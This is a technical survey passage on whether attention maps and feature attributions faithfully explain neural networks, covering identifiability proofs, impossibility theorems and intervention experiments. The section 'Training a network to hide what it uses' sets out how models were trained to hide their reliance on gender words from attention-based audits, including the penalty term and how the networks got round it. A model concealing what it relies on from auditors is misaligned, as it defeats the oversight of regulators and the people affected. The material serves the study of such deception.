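"Film" has gone from the darkest word on the map to the lightest, but the output is the same. Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that, once the text is long enough, practically any attention head has different attention weights that produce the same output.

Let *n* be the number of tokens and *d* the number of entries in a value vector. The head's output is the matrix product AT, where A holds the attention weights and T has one row per token, made from that token's value vector. A change Ã to the weights goes unnoticed by the rest of the network if

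ÃT = 0, each row of Ã sums to 0, and A + Ã ≥ 0

The first condition keeps the output the same, and the other two keep each row a valid set of attention weights. Since value vectors have *d* entries, the first condition puts at most *d* independent constraints on each row of Ã, and the second adds one more. A row has *n* unknowns, so at least *n* − *d* − 1 dimensions remain free. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions also meets the third condition. There are therefore infinitely many alternatives whenever *n* is greater than *d* + 1. The review has three tokens and single-number values, which leaves one direction. BERT's heads have *d* = 64, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447. When one token holds nearly all the weight, the weights can change very little, because the others are already close to zero and can't become negative.

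A raw attention map shows the weights the network used, but part of what it shows has no effect on the output. That part tends to grow with the length of the text, so the map can become less faithful if users start to submit longer documents.

Brunner and colleagues subtract the idle part of A, which T turns into zero, and call the remainder effective attention. They tested BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Effective and raw attention were identical below 64 tokens and became less correlated as the passages got longer. Effective attention lacked the large weights that raw attention has on the separator token in the middle layers, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that this token has short value vectors.

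Effective attention has its own problems as an explanation. Its values can be negative and need not sum to one. For the three-word review they are 0.001, 0.026 and −0.039. Multiplying the last by the value of "overlong", −3.0, gives +0.12, which would mean the word raised the score, but it actually lowered the score by 0.30. Effective attention is the smallest set of numbers that would have produced the same output, not a record of what the head did. The example is extreme because each word's value is a single number. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes "efficient attention", which removes the ambiguity and keeps the weights a probability distribution. Brunner and colleagues had considered a similar restriction, but found the result hard to interpret because it no longer cleanly separates what affects the output from what does not.

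The proof also treats the weights as numbers that can be chosen freely, but a real head has to compute them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the size of the key vectors therefore matters too, because short keys limit which weights a head can produce. The theorem does not show how many of the alternative weights a trained network could have reached. Researchers have studied this by training networks to produce different weights.

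### What attention leaves out

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out formulas for other explanations in terms of attention weights. Their text classifier has one layer of attention heads followed by a linear layer. For a single head, the gradient of the score *f* with respect to the input vector of token *t* is

∇ₜ f = αₜ WᵥᵀWₗᵀ + (αₜ / √d) · Wₗ(vₜ − v̄) · Wₖᵀq

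Here αₜ is the token's attention weight, vₜ is its value vector, and v̄ is the weighted average of all value vectors. The marker token's query is *q*, *d* is now the length of a query, and Wᵥ, Wₖ and Wₗ are the matrices for values, keys and the last layer. With several heads, the gradients are averaged.

The proof uses the product rule. A small change to a word affects the score by changing the word's value, which gives the first term. It also changes the word's key, and so how much attention the word attracts, which gives the second. As with masking, this second effect depends on whether the word's value is above or below the score *s*, through the quantity αₜ(vₜ − s). In the review, this quantity is −0.05 for "film", 0.37 for "charming" and −0.32 for "overlong".

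Both terms contain αₜ, so attention and gradients will often be correlated in this network. But the attention map omits the value vectors, the last layer and the sign. Lopardo and colleagues plot one review in which attention ranks "popular" first, but neither LIME nor any of the gradient methods does.

Their second theorem concerns LIME. For long documents in which no word repeats, and with many random samples, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately

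β ≈ (3/2) · Wₗ(αₜvₜ − αₕvₕ)

where αₕ and vₕ belong to the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's position. The proof starts from a known formula for LIME's limit, which compares the average output when a given word stays in the text with the same average for all words, and approximates those averages for long texts. So LIME roughly measures a word's contribution minus the placeholder's. If the two contribute equally, the coefficient is near zero, which makes the choice of placeholder part of the explanation. On a review of 99 tokens, the formula closely matched five actual runs of LIME.

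Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME are more informative than attention weights. Their gradient formula is exact for every setting of the parameters, but only in a one-layer model without skip connections. They warn that the correlation between attention and gradients may not hold in deeper networks.

*Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), reports a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky that attention flows are Shapley values but attention weights are not. The proof is not an endorsement of attention flow, because flow uses only attention weights, so what it divides among the words cannot in general be the model's score.

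### Class activation maps and the class score

Many convolutional image classifiers end with global average pooling, which averages each feature map over all positions, and a linear layer. Write Fₖ(p) for the value of feature map *k* at position *p*, with *P* positions in total. The class score is

s = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/P) Σₚ Fₖ(p)

where wₖ are the linear layer's weights for the class and *b* is its bias, a constant. Changing the order of the sums gives

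s = b + (1/P) Σₚ M(p), with M(p) = Σₖ wₖ Fₖ(p)

The score is the bias plus the average of M, the class activation map. Before clipping, Grad-CAM gives M/P, because the derivative of the score with respect to each Fₖ(p) is wₖ/P.

Chapagai and colleagues conclude that in such networks the map is not independent evidence about the decision. For example, if a map has four positions valued 6, 2, 0 and −4, its average is 1, and adding a bias of −0.5 gives a score of 0.5. If a tube or a text marker in an X-ray wrongly raises the score, it raises the map's average by the same amount. A doctor who trusts a finding more because its map is strongly activated is therefore counting the same evidence twice.

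The score does not determine where the activation lies. A map of 4, 0, 0 and 0 has the same average as one with 1 everywhere. The location could therefore still help to reveal errors, and the hospital study by Chapagai and colleagues tests whether it does. The usual display also breaks the identity between the score and the map's average, because setting negative values to zero can raise the average, for example from 1 to 2. If the software then scales each map to its own maximum, a barely positive finding can look as bright as a near-certain one.

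The identity holds for every network with this ending, trained or not, but it does not apply to image transformers that classify from a marker token.

### When attribution is no better than guessing

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants on income alone. It gives an applicant who earns 50,000 a score of 0.60, and would give 0.30 at an income of 20,000. Integrated gradients, with 20,000 as its baseline, gives income an attribution of 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. The applicant wants to know whether earning a little more would raise the score.

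In one possible model, the score rises by 0.01 for every extra thousand of income. In another, it rises faster, to 0.65 at 45,000, and then falls by 0.01 per thousand, to 0.55 at 55,000. Both models give 0.30 at 20,000 and 0.60 at 50,000, so income gets the same attribution in both. Yet for someone earning 50,000, a small raise would increase the score under the first model and lower it under the second.

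Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a baseline:

Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E f(X)

An attribution method is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients for reasonably smooth models.

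The user has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near an input, such as "rising" and "falling", and sees only the attributions. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of deciding correctly, each taken for the worst model that fits the description. The theorem is

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin achieves exactly 1. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models includes those that follow either description inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Ordinary neural networks can represent such functions.

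To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues keep each model's behaviour near the input fixed and change it further away until the model's average over the baseline has the required value. The two properties then imply that both models have the same attributions. Any rule the user applies to these attributions therefore gives a particular answer with the same probability *r* for both models. Because the correct answers differ, the rule is right with probability *r* for one model and 1 − *r* for the other.

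Raw attention maps fall outside the theorem because their weights sum to one whatever the score is. Plain gradients and LIME fall outside it too. This doesn't count in favour of attention weights, which have no sign. Bilodeau and colleagues also claim that a plain gradient is enough to determine perfectly whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature, a task on which complete and linear methods may do no better than guessing. But in their proof, "small enough" depends on the model. The gradient can be zero at a point even if the output rises steeply just beyond it, and it can't be used to work out how far away that rise begins.

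### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extended the negative results to gradients. They start with the set of functions the model might be, keep those that match its prediction at one input, and then keep only those that also match the explanation. They call the explanation informative if this second step lowers the set's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

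By this definition, gradients are never informative over the set of all differentiable functions with bounded output. To prove this, Günther and colleagues take the function that best fits random labels and alter it only in a tiny region around the input, so that its gradient matches the explanation. Its fit elsewhere stays the same, so the set of functions that match the explanation is as complex as the full set. For linear functions, by contrast, the value and gradient at one point determine the whole function. SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees if their size is unrestricted, but it is informative if they must be shallow. Developers can remedy the problem by also guaranteeing, for example, that the model is smooth or that the explanation holds throughout a region.

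This standard is demanding because an explanation can describe one decision correctly and still count as uninformative if it reveals too little about the rest of the model. The result also depends on what users already know, and they usually know more about a trained network than that it is differentiable.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens to feature rankings when a model is replaced. When two features are strongly correlated, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, retraining with another random seed can produce an equally good model that ranks them in the opposite order. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change, so it cannot be stable. The only way to avoid the conflict is to declare a tie, which makes the ranking incomplete. "Complete" here means that every feature has its own place in the ranking; Bilodeau and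 colleagues use the word differently. Confusingly, Caraker and colleagues summarise the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both.

The argument is four lines long and holds for any model type where such opposing pairs occur. Caraker and colleagues checked it with proof-verification software, but that check does not establish how often the pairs occur in practice. In their own survey of 77 public datasets, 68 percent had unstable rankings of features' overall importance, which are different from maps for single inputs. They propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The average is stable, but it describes a family of models, and the bank's customers deal with only one of them.

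Another option is to score groups of features instead of individual ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for attributions to whole groups.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues proves only that cases like the second loan model exist. That model may look contrived, since nobody trains a network to bend its score just outside one applicant's neighbourhood, and Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that structure from the training data or learning algorithm might make attribution methods work in practice. But a person who relies on SHAP without examining the model needs some reason to think it is not one of the bad cases, and completeness and linearity do not provide one.

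The bad cases do not have to be rare, either. Bilodeau and colleagues consider simple models such as *f*(*x*) = *ax*² − *x* at *x* = 1, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution. The output rises with *x* if *a* is above 0.5. With a baseline that averages zero and has a mean square between 0.5 and 1, the attribution is positive only if *a* is above a threshold of at least 2. The attribution therefore has the wrong sign whenever *a* is between 0.5 and 2, which happens in about 29 percent of draws.

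They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs per network, they changed one feature at a time and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and whether it moved much. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these changes about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

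The image result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it looks, because each feature was a single pixel. A map that is useless for predicting the effect of changing one pixel could still correctly show that a region matters. The tabular result is harder to dismiss, because advice to loan applicants is about changing one feature.

For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. If the output can change by at most *L* times the change in the input, *n* random trials within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

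1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With *L* = 1, five trials have a 92 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent change in output from a 5 percent change in one feature. For ten pixels of a watermark that may change together, the number rises to about 20,000. It grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method can check a suspected cause but cannot search a whole X-ray for one.

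## Experiments that change the attention weights

Brunner and colleagues proved that other attention weights could have produced the same output, but their proof does not show how much a trained network's output changes when its attention weights change. Researchers can measure that by altering the attention weights and running the rest of the network again.

This work began in 2019 with a dispute over text classifiers. The usual design was the BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions, so the vector at each position can carry information from anywhere in the text. A single attention layer then combines the vectors. Transformers have since replaced these classifiers, and the 2019 numbers are now mostly of historical interest, but the arguments about what such experiments can prove still apply.

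### Shuffled and replaced weights

If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words mattered, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both expectations in *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained BiLSTMs on seven binary classification tasks, with texts ranging from tweets to hospital discharge summaries, and on several question-answering and sentence-comparison tasks.

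"Attention is not Explanation" compared the attention weights with two other scores for each word. One was the gradient of the output, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other was the leave-one-out score, the change in the output when the word is deleted. The paper measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how many pairs of words two measures rank in the same order. It is 1 if all pairs agree and 0 if half do. For IMDb film reviews, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the two agreed on about 69 percent of pairs. Across all tasks, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out scores. On almost every task, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

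Jain and Wallace also tried a simpler encoder that processes each word on its own. Its attention weights matched the gradients much better, with average correlations from 0.48 to 0.84. Part of this agreement is automatic, because when the encoder doesn't mix information between words, the gradient for a word contains its attention weight as a factor. But attention's correlation with the leave-one-out scores also rose, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM's attention weights matched these measures less well because the BiLSTM mixes information between words.

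Kendall's tau has the weakness of counting every pair of words equally. A discharge summary has about 2,000 words. Most are irrelevant to the diagnosis, and their ranking is largely noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but pointed out that the same noise should have lowered the correlations for the simpler encoder too.

To test whether different weights lead to different predictions, they randomly shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was small for many texts, even when one word had held a large share of the weight. In the three-word review from earlier, by contrast, swapping the weights of "film" and "overlong" lowers the score from 0.17 to −1.69, because the two words have very different values. If an encoder had mixed the words so thoroughly that every position had a value close to 0.17, no set of weights could move the score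 far, and a map of those weights would give no information about the prediction.

For each text, Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 when the two sets give weight to entirely different words. For many texts, the search came close to 0.69. In one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the new one highlighted "was", but the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the output.

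The summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed the predictions for these summaries a lot, and the search rarely found very different weights that preserved them. Jain and Wallace guessed that a few words in these summaries strongly indicate the diagnosis, so moving weight away from those words changes the prediction.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

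In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They did not consider what the encoder had done to the words to produce those vectors. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of film, product and business reviews. The final attention layer was over words in some classifiers and over whole sentences in others. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one, as in the earlier masking example.

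Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item. But the extra effect was often close to zero, even when the two weights differed by 0.4. In more than four fifths of the test texts, a network that weighted sentences with a recurrent encoder kept its decision when its highest-weighted sentence was removed. That alone is weak evidence against the map, because a question about sport may contain several sentences that each identify the topic, and removing one leaves the others.

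Serrano and Smith kept removing items, in order of importance, until the decision changed. If the ranking is good, this should take few removals. In the three-word review, attention ranks "film" first, and the score turns negative only after "charming" is removed too. Scaled attention ranks "charming" first, and removing that word alone turns the score negative.

The experiment compared removing items in order of attention weight with removing them at random, by the gradient with respect to each weight, or by scaled attention. Attention often beat the random order. But in ten of the 16 networks with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention to change the decision on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Scaled attention often did slightly better than the gradient. The gradient's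 sign can show whether an item supported or opposed the decision, which a raw weight can't, and removing an opposing item only strengthens the decision.

None of these orders is guaranteed to find the smallest set of items whose removal changes the decision, since that would require trying every combination, which is far too many for a long text. In some networks all the orders did badly, and the decision on a typical text didn't change until nearly every item had been removed. Among networks with attention over words, those with recurrent encoders needed many more removals than those whose encoders used only nearby words. Without any encoder, the decision changed after far fewer removals, and raw attention did about as well as gradients or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's finding that attention matches other measures of importance more closely when each vector still represents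 one word.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A network learns its attention layer together with its other layers, but Jain and Wallace had changed the weights independently of the layers that compute them. They had also run a new search for every text. An average IMDb review has 179 words and a two-way prediction is a single number, so the search could hardly fail when it had 179 weights to adjust to match that number.

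Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using the same BiLSTM design on six of the classification tasks. The simplest was to train a network whose attention weights are all equal and never change. If it does as well as the original, the task does not need attention, and experiments on that task reveal little about attention in general. They compared F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. With equal weights, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for types of anaemia. It fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934 on two collections of news and discussion posts, which they dropped from the remaining tests. They kept SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews, as a borderline case, although its F1 fell by only 0.009.

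Next, they measured how much attention weights vary when no one tries to change them. They trained eight networks per task that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting point. On SST, the weights stayed fairly similar. For patients without diabetes, they varied a lot between seeds, which makes Jain and Wallace's very different weights for the same patients less surprising. But this variation also limits what a doctor can learn from a map, since the highlighted words in these summaries depend partly on chance.

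Wiegreffe and Pinter next tested whether the learned weights contain useful information about the words. They trained a much simpler network that processes each word separately and combines the results using weights it is given. They compared four sources of weights; the last was a network they had trained to have unusual attention. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
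|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the network with unusual attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned for itself, so the BiLSTM's weights are not arbitrary and tend to mark words that are informative about the answer. This does not show that the weights are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the BiLSTM itself reached its answer. A word can be informative about diabetes, and a high weight on it can help the simple network, even if the BiLSTM based its answer on something else.

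Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter looked for alternative weights that a network would actually compute. They trained a second network *a* to match the predictions of the original network *b* while moving its attention away, by minimising

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term is the difference between the two predictions, and the second measures how far apart the attention weights are. The constant λ sets how much the second term counts. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method must use one set of parameters for all texts.

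The two networks' weights diverged considerably, by an average of 0.41 to 0.51 depending on the task, while F1 scores stayed close to the original and predictions moved by 0.014 to 0.036. On IMDb the divergence could reach 0.691, almost the maximum, with F1 falling only to 0.888. With λ set to zero, the divergence was only 0.04 to 0.10. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is easy to manipulate, but that the text-by-text search had made it look much easier than it is. As the table shows, the manipulated weights were mostly poor guides for the simple network. The exception was Anaemia, where the second network's weights had stayed closer to the original.

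Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to the premise that a prediction has only one explanation. They argued that people use attention as one explanation among several possible ones, so finding another does not make the first false. The strength of this objection depends on what an explanation is for. If it only has to be plausible, alternatives do not count against it, and the way to judge it is to ask people. If it has to be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that alternatives matter. When a network can reach the same prediction with very different attention weights, those weights do not reveal how its outputs depend on its inputs.

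### What remains of Jain and Wallace's argument

The finding that attention in BiLSTMs ranked words differently from gradients and deletion still holds, so an attention map is not a reliable guide to the effect of deleting a word. But Jain and Wallace did not treat gradient or deletion scores as the truth, so the low agreement does not show which measure is wrong.

When shuffling all of a text's attention weights leaves the output unchanged, the original map does not show what that output depended on. Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test explains some of these cases, because a network that does not need attention will not react to changes in it. The shuffling results therefore can't support a general conclusion about attention, but the equal-weights test does little to support the maps for those texts as explanations.

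The inference from alternative weights is much weaker. The network put the weight on "waste", so "was" is not an equally good explanation just because it could have carried the weight. Even Wiegreffe and Pinter's second network does not refute the map of the first, because two networks can reach the same answer in different ways, and faithful maps of them should then differ. Their experiment does show that good predictions don't guarantee an informative map. The title *Attention is not Explanation* is too broad even for Jain and Wallace's own results, given their findings on the diabetes patients and the simpler encoder.

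### Training a network to hide what it uses

Someone who wants a misleading map can exploit this freedom. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to keep attention away from chosen words while still using them. They added a penalty to the training objective:

−λ log(1 − m)

where *m* is the share of attention on the forbidden words. With λ = 1, the penalty is 1.20 if the forbidden words get 70 percent of the attention and 0.01 if they get 1 percent. For networks with many heads, Pruthi and colleagues penalised either the average over heads or the head with the largest share, in case an auditor looked at heads one by one.

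In one task, the classifier had to tell from a short biography whether a person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues removed most female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that gender words such as "she" and "Mr" helped predict the occupation. An ordinary BiLSTM was 96.4 percent accurate and put 50.3 percent of its attention on gender words. When training penalized attention to gender words, their share fell to 0.08 percent and accuracy stayed the same. A BiLSTM trained without gender words was 93.3 percent accurate. Pruthi and colleagues got similar results with BERT, after restricting its attention so that gender words and other words could not exchange information before the final mixing.

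The reliance is clearer in a second task, where the label was the gender of the person in the biography, determined entirely by the pronouns. Without the pronouns, a BiLSTM reached only 63.3 percent accuracy. A BiLSTM penalised for attending to the pronouns reached 100 percent with less than a millionth of a percent of its attention on them, so it must have used them. The method failed in one case, where a film review was paired with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia and attention to the review was penalised. BERT could still use the review with little attention on it, but the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9 to about 61 percent.

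Pruthi and colleagues found that the networks avoided the penalty in two ways. The BiLSTM moved information from the pronouns to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. When the researchers set its attention on the pronouns to exactly zero after training, it still classified over 99 percent of biographies correctly. In the same test, the accuracy of a network without an encoder fell to about 50 percent. That network had made the pronouns' vectors longer, so they still had an effect when multiplied by a tiny weight. Norm-weighted attention, which includes vector length, should reveal the longer vectors, but it would not show where the BiLSTM's information originally came from.

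Attention could be manipulated to some extent even in translation, where attention maps had first seemed convincing. In English-to-German translation, the penalty reduced the attention on the matching source words from 20.6 to 7.0 percent, while the BLEU score fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. Reducing this attention to 1.1 percent lowered BLEU to 20.6.

These results matter most for audits. Suppose a regulator asks a company to show that its hiring software ignores gender, and the company hands over attention maps. The regulator cannot tell from the maps whether the software ignores gender or was trained to hide that it uses it. In a small test, Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students the surgeon predictions with highlighted words. The students thought gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions with ordinary attention and none with manipulated attention. They still rated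 the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones.

Three students are too few to estimate how often people would be fooled, but the evidence that attention can be manipulated does not depend on them. The experiment is not evidence that ordinary training hides anything, since the BiLSTM trained without the penalty gave gender words half of its attention. A high weight on a forbidden word gives an auditor reason to investigate further, but a low weight is reassuring only if the auditor also knows how the developer trained the model, and even then information may have moved to neighbouring words.

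### Raising attention in language models

The 2019 experiments mostly used classifiers with one attention layer. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention in language models that write text from left to right. They focused on function words, their term for articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. These words might relay information along a sentence. If they do, and if attention limits how well they do it, then increasing the attention they receive should improve predictions.

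Dangal and Shakya added a constant δ to the query-key score of every function word, in all heads and layers, before the softmax. With δ = 2, the largest value they tried, this multiplies a function word's weight by about 7.4 before rescaling. They then measured a 16 to 24 percent increase in average attention to function words five tokens back. In OPT-1.3B, for example, the average weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131.

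The effect on predictions differed between models. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.82 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.53 at longer ones, so the average effect was about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse at every setting of δ, by up to 5.03 points. Dangal and Shakya report these changes in points of "degradation", which they define only for attention weights, so it is hard to judge how large the effects on prediction are.

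Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a computation without controlling it, but their experiment has several limits. The largest model has 3.2 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. They ran the two LLaMA models with only two random seeds each, and they call the harm to the larger one preliminary. They checked the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens. At 40 to 90 tokens, where some of the null results matter most, the added constant may have changed the weights very little.

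A null result here suggests only that these models do not need more attention on function words. Their outputs could still depend on the attention they already have, so the result does not show whether attention maps explain those outputs. If the harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B is real, changing the weights changed the predictions, which means the weights help produce the predictions rather than only describe them.

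Dangal and Shakya's other argument comes from a memory test in which the models read four invented facts about people with rare names and later had to pick the right name. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above all three wrong ones in 84.0 percent of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5 percent. They take this as evidence that the decline of attention with distance does not predict memory. But attention declined more steeply in LLaMA-3.2-1B, the model that did worse, as one would expect if the decline did predict memory. Stronger evidence for their claim is that both models did better at longer distances, where average attention is lower, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

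### Averages over heads and single heads

Dangal and Shakya averaged attention over all heads and layers and applied the same change to every head and layer. An average like this can hide an important change in a single head. LLaMA-3.2-1B has 16 layers of 32 heads, or 512 heads in total. If one head raises its weight on a name from 0.1 to 0.9, the average over all heads rises by only 0.0016, even though that head may determine which name the model writes.

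Changes in different heads can also cancel out in the average attention weight while still changing the score. Suppose two heads attend to the same word with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the word has a value of 2.0 in the first head and 0 in the second. Together they add 1.6 to the score. If the heads swap weights, the average weight is still 0.5, but they add only 0.4. A uniform change like Dangal and Shakya's can cause a similar problem by improving some heads and disrupting others.

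In two further studies, average attention did not match the model's behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. In the cases where most failures occurred, average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 either way. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message inserted into a model's input. The kind that received the most attention on average did not affect the model's behaviour, and the only kind that did affect it received less. Both studies averaged over attention heads, so particular heads could still have made the difference.

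Changing the attention weights in small transformers changes their behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) tested whether 180 models with two or three layers applied a hierarchical or a linear rule to unfamiliar inputs. It replaced the attention weights with equal ones, either in every head or in one head at a time. Equalising the weights in heads that detect violations of the hierarchical rule made models follow that rule less, while equalising them in another type, called sign-matching heads, made models follow it more. In a model with both types, the average effect could be close to zero even though each type matters. This experiment is unusually relevant to attention maps because it changed only the weights, not the value vectors.

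*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) made an equally specific change in Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from training. It replaced a head's attention weights in an early snapshot with the same head's weights from a later one, kept the early values, and ranked heads by how much the probability of the correct next token changed. Many of the top heads were turning into attention sinks, where every position shifts its attention to the first token, and the study excluded them from its analysis. A sink adds little to the output, so this swap may mostly switch the head off, and a large effect would then reflect what the head did in the early snapshot.

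More often, researchers remove or replace a head's whole output. *Representations in Motion* (2026) used patching, which copies a head's activity from one run of a model into another. Patching most single heads had little or no effect on the model's answer, but patching a few in the middle layers had a large effect. Patching the top few together reproduced most of the change in behaviour, while patching the same number of random heads did almost nothing. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) removed the six most influential heads for each of two classes in a classifier. Removing a class's heads made the classifier worse at detecting that class, and removing some of the heads for positive cases slightly improved its detection of negative ones.

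Removing a head removes both its attention weights and its values, so the experiment can show that the head matters but not that its attention map is faithful. Even a head with a striking attention pattern may not be necessary. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) picked the five heads in each model that attended most strongly in the pattern of an induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Such heads help a model continue repeated text. Removing all five eliminated between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the model's gain from repetition. The smallest loss was in GPT-2-large, which has 720 heads, and the paper attributes it to other heads compensating. Removing a head from a large model can therefore have little effect even if the head contributed to the output in the original run.

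The result can also depend on where the code zeroes a head. An attention layer computes the outputs of its heads and then blends them with another matrix. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared zeroing a head before this blending, which is the correct method, with zeroing the corresponding numbers afterwards, when they already contain contributions from every head. On a copying task, the effects measured in these two ways had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. With the correct method, five heads had a larger effect than random heads and than other heads from the same layers, and this held on new data. It was less certain that they served copying in particular. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a head as specific to a task only if removing it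 damages that task and barely affects unrelated ones, and the five heads did not reliably meet this criterion.

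## Experiments that remove inputs, scramble the model or plant a known answer

Experiments that change the attention weights can only test attention maps. To compare an attention map with a gradient map or LIME, researchers need tests that work on any set of importance scores. They can remove the highest-scored parts of the input and measure how much the output changes. They can scramble the network's learned parameters and check whether the map changes. They can also train a network on data with a planted clue, so that they know beforehand what its decisions depend on.

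Researchers were slow to adopt such tests. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) reviewed 50 works, 32 of which had either no standardised evaluation of their explanations or only an informal one.

### Removing the highest-scored words

Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives its predicted class for the input x, and let R be the highest-scored parts of x. Then

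comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words that mattered lowers the probability of the predicted class. Its sufficiency should be close to zero or negative, because those words should support the prediction on their own. Some papers redefine sufficiency so that higher is better, which makes results easy to misread.

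Suppose a simple classifier scores the review "superb cast and moving script". The score s starts at −0.5, rises by 2 for "superb" and by 1.5 for "moving", and ignores the other words. The total is 3, which the usual formula, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), converts to a probability of 0.953 for "positive". One map ranks "superb" first, another ranks "cast" first, and R is the top word in the map being tested.

| Top word | Without it | On its own | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
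|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.731 | 0.818 | 0.222 | 0.135 |
| "cast" | 0.953 | 0.378 | 0 | 0.575 |

Both measures correctly rate the first map as better. Now suppose that "superb" and "moving" each add 5 to the score. The probability is almost 1, and without "superb" it is still 0.989. Comprehensiveness falls to 0.011 because "moving" is enough by itself, even though "superb" matters more than before. A low value can therefore mean either that the map is poor or that other words in the text support the same prediction.

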